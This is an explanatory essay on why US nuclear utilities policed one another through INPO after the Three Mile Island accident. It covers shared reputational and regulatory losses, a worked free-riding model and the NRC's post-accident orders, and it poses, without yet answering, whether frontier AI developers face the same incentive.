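# Shared fate among nuclear utilities as the incentive for industry self-policing, and whether AI developers face the same incentive

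## Three Mile Island, INPO and the phrase "hostages of each other"

Shared fate is the condition in which one company's accident imposes serious losses on other companies in its industry. The usual example is American nuclear power after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Later that year, the electric utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that sends engineers from one company to evaluate another's plants. This is a form of self-policing, in which companies inspect one another and press the weakest to improve without a government order. The utilities' leaders said they did this because each operator was a hostage of the rest, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on the episode *Hostages of Each Other*.

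*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), presents nuclear power as an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, though it also stresses the role of government regulation. Whether the nuclear example applies to AI depends on what happened in 1979 and how much of it the hostage remark explains.

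### The accident

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, alarms sounded in the control room of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. Time magazine reported that the technicians had heard those alarms before and did not panic. General Public Utilities, a holding company, owned the plant through its subsidiary Metropolitan Edison. Unit 2 had begun operating the year before.

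The accident began with a fault in the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency supply that was replacing it. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and without enough water around it, part of the core melted.

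Some radioactive gas escaped over the following days, but too little to give local residents a detectable dose above the natural background, and nobody was injured. The danger seemed greater at the time, and on 30 March the governor of Pennsylvania issued an advisory evacuation (Walker, *Three Mile Island*, 2004).

The physical damage was largely confined to one company's site, but the political damage spread to the rest of the industry. On 31 October 1979 two congressional committees held a joint hearing on the accident. The U.S. Congress's *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), the published record of that hearing, contains hardly any argument that the problem was peculiar to Metropolitan Edison. Senator Gary Hart asked whether nuclear plants in general had become too large and complex to run and regulate safely. Representative Morris Udall said that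 before the accident he had begun to accept the industry's assurances, after some 400 reactor-years of operation without a death. He now leaned towards a moratorium on construction permits until the industry and its regulators had corrected their failings. The Senate had already voted for a limited construction ban. Such a moratorium would have applied to careful and careless utilities alike.

The accident's effect on the industry is easy to overstate. Victor Gilinsky, one of the five federal nuclear commissioners, argued in January 1980, in *The impact of Three Mile Island*, that the accident had brought very serious problems to an industry already in serious trouble. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 plants that American utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 that they cancelled. Ellis, a retired admiral who had run INPO,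 gives these figures before describing INPO's founding, but the accident cannot account for all 97 cancellations, because utilities were cancelling plants well before March 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

### Many utilities, one regulator

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and allowed private companies to own reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission then had to both promote and license the new industry, two duties that proved incompatible. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the licensing side became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The "licensees" in the hostage remark were the companies that held NRC licences, mainly electric utilities (Blandford and May, 2012, *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*).

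By 1979 there were 70 commercial plants, supplying more than a tenth of the country's electricity, according to *Nuclear Energy*, an essay the reactor pioneer Alvin Weinberg wrote after the accident. Many separate companies ran them. Most were regional monopolies, so a utility in Michigan could not expect to win Metropolitan Edison's customers in Pennsylvania. Public commissions set their prices. Taylor and Wolak (2012) point out in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that regulated revenues limited what an owner stood to gain from taking risks, so a utility could not make a great deal of money by running its reactors hard and skimping on safety.

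The reactors were also much alike. Nearly all used ordinary water as coolant and came from one of four manufacturers, so a weakness at one plant was often present at others. The type of valve that stuck at Three Mile Island had failed in the same way eleven times before, but nobody had shared the experience with other plants. One of those failures happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recognised the problem before it could damage the core. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Twenty Years After Three Mile Island* (1999), an article in the trade association's newsletter, conceded that sharing that lesson might have prevented the accident.

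### What the Kemeny Commission asked for

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, released at the end of October 1979, described problems far beyond the stuck valve. Utility executives had treated nuclear plants like coal-fired ones, watching their output and leaving the rest to the people on site. Operators had come to believe that a plant was safe if it satisfied the rules. Companies made little effort to learn from each other's mishaps, and the commission found a general lack of professionalism among reactor staff.

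Much of the Kemeny Commission's report concerned the NRC, which the commission wanted to rebuild under a single administrator. The report also said that government should prescribe strict standards, but that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill quoted those words three decades later, when it was looking for a model for offshore drilling. The Kemeny Commission could only make recommendations. Its proposal for the NRC was not adopted, and the agency kept its five commissioners.

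### The founding of INPO

The utilities did not wait for the Kemeny commission's report. INPO's leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in a briefing on the institute's origins that by April and May of 1979, many in the industry saw that they had better set up some way to help each other with safety. INPO was formally founded in December, two months after the report. It is more accurate to say that the Kemeny commission strongly endorsed a plan the utilities already had than that INPO was a response to the commission's demand.

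William "Bill" Lee, the president of Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas with a large nuclear programme, pushed hardest for INPO. According to a memorial tribute from the National Academies, the industry asked him to lead the recovery effort at Three Mile Island while politicians were calling for plants to close. Lee argued that the industry could learn from the accident instead, and the tribute traces INPO to that idea. He was its first chairman, from 1979 to 1982. UNC Charlotte's *Biography of William States Lee III* also credits him with leading a national movement to bring the nuclear operators together. Memorials are generous to their subjects, and other chief executives sat on the first board, but these accounts don't credit anyone else with founding INPO. The board chose Eugene Wilkinson as the institute's first president. He was a retired admiral from the Navy's nuclear programme,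 which had an outstanding safety record.

Lee presented the effort as the industry's own. In the autumn of 1979, six months after the accident, he told a television audience that, "government or no government," the utilities were not satisfied with the way things had been. But government was also a factor, since Congress was debating a moratorium at the time.

### What INPO does

INPO's main activity is peer evaluation. The oil spill commission described the process as it stood in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites and INPO visited each site every two years. Each team had about twenty people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for a year and a half or two years, and the rest were working engineers and managers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the company under review. The team spent two weeks studying plant data,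 two weeks on site and a week or more writing up. Its members watched the staff at work, including in simulated emergencies. They did not use a checklist, because INPO thought checklists encouraged the attitude Kemeny had criticised.

The plant then had to say how it would address each problem. Only the utilities' chief executives and site managers saw the results, though INPO notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. The chief executives learned one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, which became the main source of pressure on the laggards.

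INPO also collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons without naming the plant, and it accredits the utilities' training programmes. These two functions address the Davis-Besse failure and the complaint about professionalism fairly directly. The utilities provide all of INPO's funding, in proportion to the number of reactors each owns. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and its staff of about 400 included about 60 on loan from member companies. The board consists mainly of utility chief executives, so the institute answers to the companies it inspects. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Lee took the model abroad, and operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989.

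### Who said "hostage"

Two scholarly papers quote the "hostage" remark and cite page 2 of Rees's book for it, but they attribute it to different men. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), attribute it to INPO's founding chairman, whom they do not name but who must be Lee. In their version, he recalls that it "hit us" that an event at any American nuclear plant could and would affect every other, and concludes, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Taylor and Wolak attribute almost the same sentence, with "every other" in place of "each other", to Walter J. McCarthy Jr., the chief executive of Detroit Edison, in a speech to his fellow nuclear chief executives. They report that McCarthy added that "we truly are all in this together".

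Rees may quote both men on the page, and one of the papers may have merged them. Lee certainly used the metaphor. The Nuclear Energy Institute newsletter quotes him as saying, at some later date, that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us". This wording is more specific than the other because it identifies the worst operator as the one holding everyone else hostage. It seems safest to conclude that the metaphor was in circulation among the executives who built INPO, and that the compact form, "hostages of each other", is Rees's 1994 title.

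According to the publisher's summary of Rees (1994), *Hostages of Each Other*, the accident spurred an extraordinary transformation in the standards, operation and management of American nuclear plants, and the industry's self-regulation was surprisingly successful. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practice before 1979 as appalling and INPO as a powerful force in the changes that followed. He calls this kind of regulation "communitarian", meaning that the members of a community hold one another to shared norms, and his chapters on it are titled "Industrial Morality" and "Communal Pressure".

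### Two claims in one remark

The hostage remark combines two claims. The first is that an accident at one plant seriously harmed utilities that had nothing to do with it. The second is that this shared exposure led the utilities to police one another. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt that shared losses produced INPO.

The executives' words are evidence of what they believed about the losses, and Udall's change of mind suggests they had grounds for that belief. Their words are weaker evidence of how large the losses were, because McCarthy was addressing the people whose money and cooperation the new institute needed. A speaker would tell such an audience "we are all in this together" whether the danger was great or moderate.

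It is harder to establish that shared fate led the utilities to found INPO. Taylor and Wolak state outright that the utilities formed it because they recognised that the viability of the whole industry depended on there being no accidents. The oil spill commission also held that INPO came about because it served the industry's self-interest. Barnett and King, who find the general theory plausible, warn against what the sociologist Mark Granovetter called "bad functionalism", in which a scholar sees an institution, works out what problem it might solve, and infers that the problem created it. INPO is well suited to an industry with a shared fate, but that alone does not show why the utilities founded it.

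The promoters of nuclear power realised as early as the mid-1950s, Walker and Wellock recount, that an accident could destroy the industry or set it back by many years. Yet the industry created nothing like INPO for a quarter of a century, and the utilities began planning it only within weeks of a real accident. Perhaps the danger had to become vivid before anyone would act on it. But the accident also brought the threat of a moratorium, which gave the utilities a reason to show Congress some reform quickly. They also learned from it that other companies' experience was valuable in itself. In 1980 American reactors produced 57.6 percent of the electricity they could have produced. By 1998, the trade association's newsletter reported, the figure was 79.5 percent, and the utility executives it interviewed attributed much of the gain to sharing good practice. A company would want that improvement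 even if no accident elsewhere could ever hurt it.

Being hostages of each other also doesn't guarantee that utilities will help police the industry. A utility that believed everything McCarthy said in his speech could still have left the others to do the inspections and pay for them.

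## When a shared loss gives a company reason to police its rivals

Simple arithmetic shows how companies can share a danger and still do nothing about it. Suppose an industry has n companies, each running one plant. An accident at a plant costs its owner L and costs each of the other n − 1 companies, its peers, a smaller amount E, called the spillover loss. The owner can buy a safety measure that costs c and cuts the probability of an accident by d.

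Making a loss less likely by d is worth, on average, d times the size of the loss. The owner therefore gains dL from the measure, and buys it only if dL is more than c. Each peer gains dE and pays nothing. The industry as a whole gains

d(L + (n − 1)E)

and comes out ahead whenever that sum is more than c. The trouble arises when c is more than dL but less than the industry's gain. In that range an owner looking after its own money will refuse a measure that would leave the companies, taken together, better off.

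### An illustrative example

This example uses illustrative figures for an industry of 50 companies. An accident costs the company that has it $2 billion and each of the others $40 million. A safety measure costs $25 million and lowers the company's probability of an accident by one percentage point. For $5 million, the others can police the company until it adopts the measure.

| Who decides, and on what | Expected gain | Cost | Worth it? |
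|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, on the safety measure | $20 million | $25 million | No |
| The whole industry, on the safety measure | $39.6 million | $25 million | Yes |
| One peer, on policing the owner alone | $0.4 million | $5 million | No |
| All 49 peers, on policing the owner together | $19.6 million | $5 million | Yes |

The owner declines, because it would pay $25 million for a $20 million benefit. No single peer will police the owner, since it would spend $5 million to protect $400,000. But the 49 peers together have almost four times the cost of policing at stake, and if they split the bill equally, each pays about $102,000. Shared fate therefore gives companies a motive to set up a jointly funded organisation, but hardly any motive to police a careless rival on their own.

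The owner would accept this, even though the measure leaves it $5 million worse off, because it also benefits when the other 49 owners adopt the measure. Suppose all 50 plants lack the measure, and the companies agree that everyone will adopt it and pay $5 million towards inspections. Each company spends $30 million in total. It gains $20 million from its own measure and $0.4 million from each of the other 49, or $39.6 million in all. Each company therefore finishes $9.6 million ahead and would choose this scheme over no scheme.

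Each company would do even better if the other 49 joined and it stayed out. It would spend nothing and gain $19.6 million from the others' precautions, $10 million more than each member would get.

### Free-riding on safety and on policing

The outsider is free-riding, which means it benefits from something others pay for. A company can free-ride on safety by skipping a precaution and relying on everyone else's good record. It can also free-ride on policing by letting others pay for the inspectors. A joint organisation deals with careless owners, but each company would prefer that the others fund it.

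Barnett and King recount that the work of the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin in the 1960s led many scholars to expect that voluntary schemes of this kind would never get started, because each participant does better by defecting. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom then collected cases in which people had made such schemes work. Users of fisheries, forests and groundwater had sustained a common resource where they could negotiate rules, watch one another and enforce what they had agreed. Hotel owners at Niagara Falls similarly limited development that would have spoiled the view.

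The example of the single plant and the $5 million inspection suggests one way an organisation can survive a good deal of free-riding. Suppose companies drop out one at a time while the rest split the bill. With 13 contributors, each pays about $385,000 for a benefit of $400,000. With 12, each would have to pay about $417,000, which is more than the benefit. If any of the last 13 left, the arrangement would therefore end, and that company would lose slightly more than it saved. A core of 13 could hold together while 36 others contribute nothing.

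Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports a result of this type from the economists Segerson and Dawson, who showed that fear of a scheme's collapse can keep some companies in it. He presumes that the companies with the most to lose stay. That is plausible, but the companies in the example are all alike, and each would rather be one of the 36. They could easily keep arguing over who belongs to the core until none of them stays. Barnett and King, whose evidence comes from the chemical industry, admit they cannot say why companies keep paying for a benefit that non-members also receive.

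A company can also join and then not do what the scheme requires. Lenox calls such members laggards. They want the respectability of membership, and if nobody checks on them they can get it with little effort. A scheme without inspections may attract the worst performers, because they have the most to hide. In the example, the $5 million has to pay for an inspection thorough enough to change what the owner does. A cheaper scheme that relies on members' own reports of their safety might not reduce the probability of an accident.

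### When a rival's accident is good for business

A peer may also gain from an accident elsewhere, for instance by picking up customers from the company that had it. If this diversion gain is G, the peer's net loss is E − G, and it benefits from policing only when E exceeds G. If G is larger, the peer profits from the accident and has no financial reason to want its rival to be careful.

Even when E exceeds G, the difference may be too small to justify paying for inspectors. In the example, the 49 peers would together gain 0.49 × (E − G), so a $5 million inspection is worthwhile only if E − G is more than about $10.2 million. If E is $40 million and the diversion gain G is $30 million, each peer would still lose $10 million from an accident but would have no reason to pay its share of the inspection.

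American utilities had little to gain in this way in 1979, since most were regional monopolies. Evidence on product recalls suggests that even companies that sell to the same buyers can lose from one another's disasters. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that one drug company's recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company doing the recall. Share prices reflect what investors expect from both effects together, so these falls are estimates of E − G. General Motors presumably won over some Ford and Chrysler customers, but its shares still fell. Barnett and King acknowledge that research of this kind had not isolated the reason.

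G will also differ among peers. A company near the accident may gain customers while one far away gains none, and then the two will disagree about how much to spend on inspectors.

### Why outsiders punish the innocent

E is large only if customers, investors or officials hold an accident against companies that did not have one. One reason they might is shared reputation, the public's trust in an industry as a whole when outsiders cannot tell its members apart. In a 2002 book chapter, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons", by analogy with a fishery or pasture that any one user can ruin for the rest. In Barnett and King's summary, a commons exists as soon as a company's behaviour affects what people think of its rivals, but not if observers can judge each company on its own conduct. Their example is contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of salad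 products from companies that had no contamination.

Other spillovers harm innocent companies regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A government may apply one rule to a whole industry because that is easier to administer. When American officials could not establish which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. Protesters sometimes target one well-known company among many similar ones, as they did with Nike and Starbucks, whose suppliers treated workers no worse than their competitors' suppliers did. They could have chosen any company in those industries.

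These causes determine what a careful company can do for itself. If the public cannot see how careful the company is, it can try to show them, though Lenox doubts that this works well. Outsiders have trouble interpreting one company's safety figures when its competitors publish none, and activists may target the company that disclosed because it is the only one they can examine. A good reputation helps even less if the problem is a rule that applies to every company. In both cases, the company may do better by pressing its rivals to be more careful.

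### How a shared reputation weakens care

Shared reputation also weakens the owner's own incentive to prevent accidents. In the example, an accident costs the industry $3,960 million, of which $2,000 million falls on the owner and $1,960 million on its peers. If the public could see exactly who was at fault and directed the whole loss at the owner, the safety measure would be worth $39.6 million to the owner, who would buy it for $25 million without pressure from an inspector. When part of the loss falls on the peers instead, they gain a reason to police the owner, but the owner has less reason to be careful, which is part of why the policing is needed.

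In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper published as a journal article in 1996, the economist Jean Tirole assumes that a group's reputation reflects the average past behaviour of its members. Collective reputations exist when outsiders see something of each member's record and fill in the rest from what they know of the group. Members would have no incentive to protect the group's name if outsiders could see nothing of what individuals did, and the name would not matter if outsiders could see everything, because they would judge each person separately.

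In Tirole's model a buyer meets a new supplier in each period. She can offer him a valuable job, or a lesser one in which cheating would do less damage. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest do whatever pays. The buyer may find out that a supplier has cheated before, but she may not. In the simplest version, a supplier of the calculating type stays honest only if

gain from cheating < x × δ × V

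Here x is the probability that a buyer learns of the supplier's past cheating, δ is a number below 1 that measures how much the supplier cares about the next period, and V is the extra benefit of getting the valuable job. If x is close to zero, so is the right-hand side, and the supplier cheats however valuable the reputation of suppliers as a group is. For a plant owner, cheating would mean skipping a precaution, which outsiders seldom notice until there is an accident.

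The inequality also assumes that a supplier with a clean record will get the valuable job. If enough suppliers have cheated in the past, buyers stop believing clean records and offer everyone the lesser job. Suppliers then gain nothing from honesty, so the calculating ones cheat and the suspicion is justified. Tirole shows that the same population can settle into either trust or suspicion. Under some further assumptions, a single bad episode permanently moves it from trust to suspicion, because newcomers inherit the suspicion and gain nothing by disproving it. A brief crackdown does not restore trust. If industries behave at all like this, an accident that destroys a shared reputation could hurt the peers for far longer than the few bad years they might expect, and they could not repair that reputation by each quietly improving its own plant.

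Tirole's other version of the model is closer to self-policing. Car buyers don't know which workers built their car, so they judge the manufacturer by the average quality of its cars. The manufacturer can sometimes trace bad work to the person responsible and fire them. This threat is stronger in a firm with a good reputation, because customers pay the firm more and its jobs are more worth keeping. Tirole notes that if no one inside the firm could trace bad work either, it could never build a reputation for quality. INPO's inspectors had a similar inside view of utilities. But unlike a firm that can fire a worker, the utilities had no power to force one of their members out of the nuclear business.

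*Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the individual company. It models an industry of identical firms, each of which can pay to eliminate its own risk of an accident. A firm that has an accident may owe compensation. Each accident also damages the reputation of every firm in the industry, including the one at fault, and does more damage than the one before. If this effect is very weak and compensation alone does not justify the precaution, no firm pays for it, but if the effect is very strong, every firm does, even without policing.

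At intermediate strengths, some firms take care and others do not, even though they are identical, because preventing an accident is worth most when many other accidents are likely. Once enough firms are careful, the next firm can save its money, since one more accident in a mostly safe industry does comparatively little damage. In Tirole's model, by contrast, suppliers have more reason to be honest when the others are. The two models therefore differ on whether good behaviour in an industry encourages more of it or leads to free-riding.

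Baniak and Grajzl also treat the shared reputational loss differently. They add it to whatever the firm at fault already suffers, which gives that firm one more reason to be careful. In the example above, the peers' loss was subtracted from the loss a perfectly informed public would have imposed on the owner, so the owner had less reason to be careful. Which treatment is more realistic depends on what outsiders can see. After Three Mile Island, everyone knew the plant was Metropolitan Edison's, so the company's own loss was bound to be heavy. But the public could not tell which of the other utilities had been running their plants well, so those utilities could expect little credit for it.

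None of these incentives fully reflects the harm to people who live near the plants. Baniak and Grajzl point out that a company may not pay for all the harm it does, because it goes bankrupt, the law caps its liability or victims never sue. A reputational loss can make up for this, but it can also push firms into precautions that cost society more than they save. The companies in the example would jointly refuse a measure costing $45 million, because it is worth only $39.6 million to them, even if it prevented several times that amount in harm to their neighbours.

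The peers can also protect themselves without making any plant safer, by limiting the damage each accident does to the industry's reputation. Barnett and King mention joint lobbying, advertising and coordinated reassurance after an accident. Peers can also try to keep bad news quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that other plant owners pressed for the settlement that abruptly ended the case. Fear of a shared loss led those owners to protect the industry's image.

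### Conditions for policing

The model gives five conditions under which a shared loss is likely to lead companies to police one another.

- Spillovers must be large. They depend on how well outsiders can act together. King, Lenox and Barnett argued, in passages that Baniak and Grajzl quote, that numerous, distant and dissimilar critics will struggle to put pressure on an industry. Companies at the start of a supply chain also have less to fear from boycotts, because the public rarely sees their products.

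- Diversion gains must be small. A price regulator or a regional monopoly can keep them small, and so can a public reaction so broad that customers leave the whole industry and do not simply switch suppliers.

- The companies must be few. Suppose the peers' combined loss stays at $1,960 million however many of them there are. With 49 peers, each gains $0.4 million from the safety measure. With three, each gains about $6.5 million, and any one of them would pay the $5 million for policing by itself. There is a complication, which is that a concentrated industry may have enough market power to shrug off outside pressure, and this would make the spillovers smaller. It also helps if the companies resemble each other. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, find that producers can create a common reputation only if they are not too different.

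- Conduct must be visible to the other companies. They need to know who is careless before an accident happens, which requires people who understand the work and have access to the site. It must not be equally visible to the public, because the public would then blame only the careless company and the others would have little to fear.

- The companies must have some means of pressure. In the scheme covering all 50 plants, a member that skips the safety measure is $5 million better off than one that adopts it, and a company that never joins is $10 million better off. The pressure has to cost them more than that.

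The last condition is hard for modern companies to meet. Lenox describes New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and medieval Mediterranean merchants who shut out traders caught cheating. A company that destroyed a rival's equipment would be breaking the law, and antitrust rules forbid companies from jointly boycotting a competitor or raising its costs. Companies can still expel a rival, but mostly have no other punishment available, and expulsion hurts only if membership was worth having. A company can also resign before it is expelled. Lenox suggests that governments could help by rewarding members, for example with easier permits, or by allowing companies to punish those that do not comply. He adds that companies allowed to punish a rival over safety might also use that permission to fix prices or keep out competitors.

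## What regulators imposed on utilities that had no accident

After Three Mile Island, much of the spillover loss to other utilities (E in the earlier arithmetic) came from NRC orders. Investors also marked down other companies' shares, and utilities later contributed to the cleanup, but the NRC acted first, sending out instructions four days after the accident. Over the next two years it closed some plants, delayed licences for others and required changes at all of them. Costs varied enormously among utilities, and researchers still disagree about how much of the industry's decline the accident caused.

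### The other Babcock & Wilcox reactors

Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the damaged reactor, had also supplied seven reactors to utilities that had no part in the accident. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979) lists these reactors and their owners. Duke Power ran three at Oconee in South Carolina. Florida Power had Crystal River 3, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District had Rancho Seco in California, and Arkansas Power & Light had Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One. The seventh was Toledo Edison's Davis-Besse, where operators had dealt with an earlier stuck valve in time.

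The steam generators in these reactors, which use the reactor's heat to make steam for the turbine, held little water and could boil dry within minutes if the supply failed, as it had at the start of the accident. *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), the NRC's first bulletin on the accident, dated 1 April, gave the owners ten days to report how their plants would cope with the same events and whether anything similar had already happened there. They also had to check that their safety valves were in the right positions and that their operators knew not to override automatic safety systems without good cause. Owners of other makes of reactor received the bulletin for information only and did not have to reply.

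The commissioners then debated whether to close the Babcock & Wilcox plants. Time's *Nixing Nukes* described critics who wanted every nuclear plant in the country shut. Others answered that most plants had fairly good safety records, and that it would be bad to lose so much generating capacity in summer, when demand for electricity soars. The NRC acted only on the Babcock & Wilcox plants. At the end of April the owners agreed to close their plants, or keep them closed if they were already down for other work, until they had made a first set of changes. In May the NRC turned these agreements into orders. The owners had to make the backup water supply to the steam generators more dependable and install a device to shut the reactor down automatically when the main supply failed. They also had to write new instructions for handling small leaks and train their operators on a simulator.

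Rancho Seco closed at the end of April, and on 27 June the NRC told its owner that the reactor could resume operation. The two months of closure might have cost the utility roughly $16 million to $31 million. The reactor could produce about 900 megawatts, and American reactors then averaged about 60 percent of their capacity, so the utility lost around 780,000 megawatt-hours. The estimate assumes that each megawatt-hour cost $20 to $40 more to replace than to generate from nuclear fuel. The other plants reopened on various dates that spring and summer. Some would have been closed for maintenance for part of that time anyway, which reduced the loss.

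Duke owned three of the seven reactors, more than any other utility, and its president, Bill Lee, did more than anyone else to create INPO. Owning those reactors may have made him keener to create it, although Duke also had a lot to lose on several reactors of another make that it was building.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close plants that shared a flaw even without an accident. On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, it ordered five plants to shut down because one engineering firm had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. Utilities therefore already knew that a fault in someone else's work could close their plants. After the accident, they also had to consider that mistakes by another utility's operators could close them.

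### Two reversals in four months

The NRC soon made demands of other plants as well. It issued nine bulletins between 1 April and 26 July, according to its *Measures to Mitigate Small-Break Loss-of-Coolant Accidents and Loss-of-Feedwater Accidents*. Which bulletins a plant received depended on its design.

The instruction on when to switch off reactor pumps caused particular confusion. Babcock & Wilcox, Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering all made pressurised water reactors, in which large pumps push water through the core. Before the accident, Westinghouse and its customers generally held that operators should switch off all these pumps promptly if the reactor began to leak. But at Three Mile Island the core damage occurred after the operators had switched off the last pump. In April the NRC therefore told Babcock & Wilcox owners to keep at least one pump running in each cooling loop,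 and gave similar instructions to owners of the other two makes.

By July the manufacturers' calculations supported the opposite advice. For a certain range of small leaks, running the pumps forced out more water than the emergency system could replace. If the pumps then stopped, too little water would remain to cover the core, and Babcock & Wilcox calculated that the fuel could stay uncovered for about ten minutes. On 26 July the NRC told every owner of a pressurised water reactor to switch off all the pumps at once when pressure fell and the emergency supply came on. Westinghouse's customers had rewritten their procedures twice in four months and ended up with roughly the ones they had started with.

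The July bulletin also gave owners 30 days to analyse a range of leaks and 45 days to revise their emergency procedures and retrain their operators. Owners had to propose a way of switching off the pumps automatically and keep at least two licensed operators in the control room whenever the reactor was running. Filling one post around the clock takes at least five people, so any utility that had managed with a single operator took on a permanent expense. These demands imposed real costs on companies that had done nothing wrong, but did not require most plants to stop producing electricity.

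### The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the damaged one beside it, was shut down for refuelling when the accident happened. On 2 July 1979, five days after it cleared Rancho Seco, the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut indefinitely. *TMI Chronology*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that the governor of Pennsylvania strongly opposed any restart until the company had resolved several serious issues. In August the NRC set up a board to hold hearings on whether the reactor could run safely. Most of the issues before the board concerned the managerial, financial and technical resources of the parent company, General Public Utilities.

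Unit 1 did not restart until 1985. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* attributes the six-year wait to technical complications, legal challenges and disputes among local activists, made worse by mishandled communications. The reactor then ran until 2019.

One company owned both units, so this loss fell on the utility that had the accident, but it still allows a useful comparison. Rancho Seco and Unit 1 had the same manufacturer and much the same design, yet Rancho Seco was closed for two months and Unit 1 for six years. The NRC could evidently distinguish between owners when it had time to examine them. Other utilities suffered mainly because they had bought similar equipment or were subject to the same rules, and much less because the regulator failed to distinguish them from Metropolitan Edison.

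### The pause in licensing

An American utility in the 1970s needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. After the accident, the NRC moved its licensing staff to the emergency and to a review of its rules, and it stopped issuing licences. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022), a statistical study of how nuclear regulation tightened, dates the end of this pause to February 1980, about eleven months after the accident. The agency at first permitted only low-power testing, and it issued the first full-power licence since the accident to North Anna 2 in Virginia in August 1980.

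The pause cost nothing to a utility whose reactors were all running, but it was very expensive for one with a finished reactor and no licence. If a company had borrowed $1 billion at 12 percent interest to build a plant, each year of waiting would cost it $120 million in interest, or about $330,000 a day. It would also have to buy the electricity that the new plant should have been producing, or generate it elsewhere.

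A court ruling could also freeze licensing. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had failed to assess the environmental effects of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland as a new law required. Reactor licensing then stopped for 18 months, longer than after Three Mile Island. A dispute over one company's plant had held up the whole industry, but the utilities did not found anything like INPO in response. Inspecting one another's plants would hardly have helped, because the court had found fault with the regulator.

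### The Action Plan

While reviewing its rules, the NRC listed everything it might change as a result of the accident, in its own work as well as the utilities'. It circulated drafts of this list, the TMI Action Plan (NUREG-0660), from late 1979 and published it in May 1980. In November the agency published *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements* (NUREG-0737), which contained only the items the commissioners had so far approved for reactors, with deadlines and technical explanations.

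The industry's most detailed cost estimate covers a draft of about 51 items that the NRC had not yet ordered. In February 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, assembled engineers from utilities, manufacturers and consulting firms for four days to produce it. AIF (1980) put the cost to operating plants and those more than a quarter built at $3.5 billion in capital spending and $32 billion in delays and lost output. Plants at an earlier stage would add another $1 billion. The cost for a single reactor ranged from $28 million to $700 million, plus about 100 years of engineers' working time.

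At about 100 engineer-years per reactor, the total of 13,000 implies that the estimate covered some 130 reactors. The average reactor would then need about $27 million of new equipment and other capital work, and lose about $246 million through delay and closure. Delay and closure therefore made up about nine-tenths of the expected cost. The bottom of the range presumably describes an operating plant that could make its changes during a refuelling shutdown, and the top describes a large plant whose completion would be delayed for years.

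These figures may be too high. The trade association was trying to persuade the NRC to shorten the list, and it warned of "grave impacts" if the agency refused. Its estimate covered the whole draft, but the NRC later approved only some of the plan for reactors. The figures may also be too low, because they left out everything the NRC had already ordered, including the changes in the 1979 bulletins. The association also warned that a few vaguely worded items, such as filters that would let gas escape safely from a reactor building in a severe accident, could cost more than all the rest combined. The $35.5 billion is best read as what the industry feared in early 1980, not as a record of what utilities later spent.

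The association also argued on safety grounds that if the NRC demanded everything at once, utilities would take engineers away from the most valuable changes to work on marginal ones. It asked the agency to rank the items and let plants start up before finishing all of them. This advice was self-interested, but the reversal over the pumps shows that haste could produce bad instructions.

### The price of waiting

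The cost of delay also made it hard for a utility to argue with the regulator. Congress's auditors at the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, studied how the NRC imposed backfits, which are changes to plants it has already approved. They found that, in practice, NRC staff did not analyse whether each change would substantially improve safety. While reviewing an application for an operating licence, staff would ask whether the plant needed some extra measure. The utility could refuse, but it usually complied because complying cost less than leaving the plant idle until the NRC settled the question. Two applicants installed instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction, at a cost of about $100,000 a plant, equal to about seven hours' interest for the company with $1 billion of debt.

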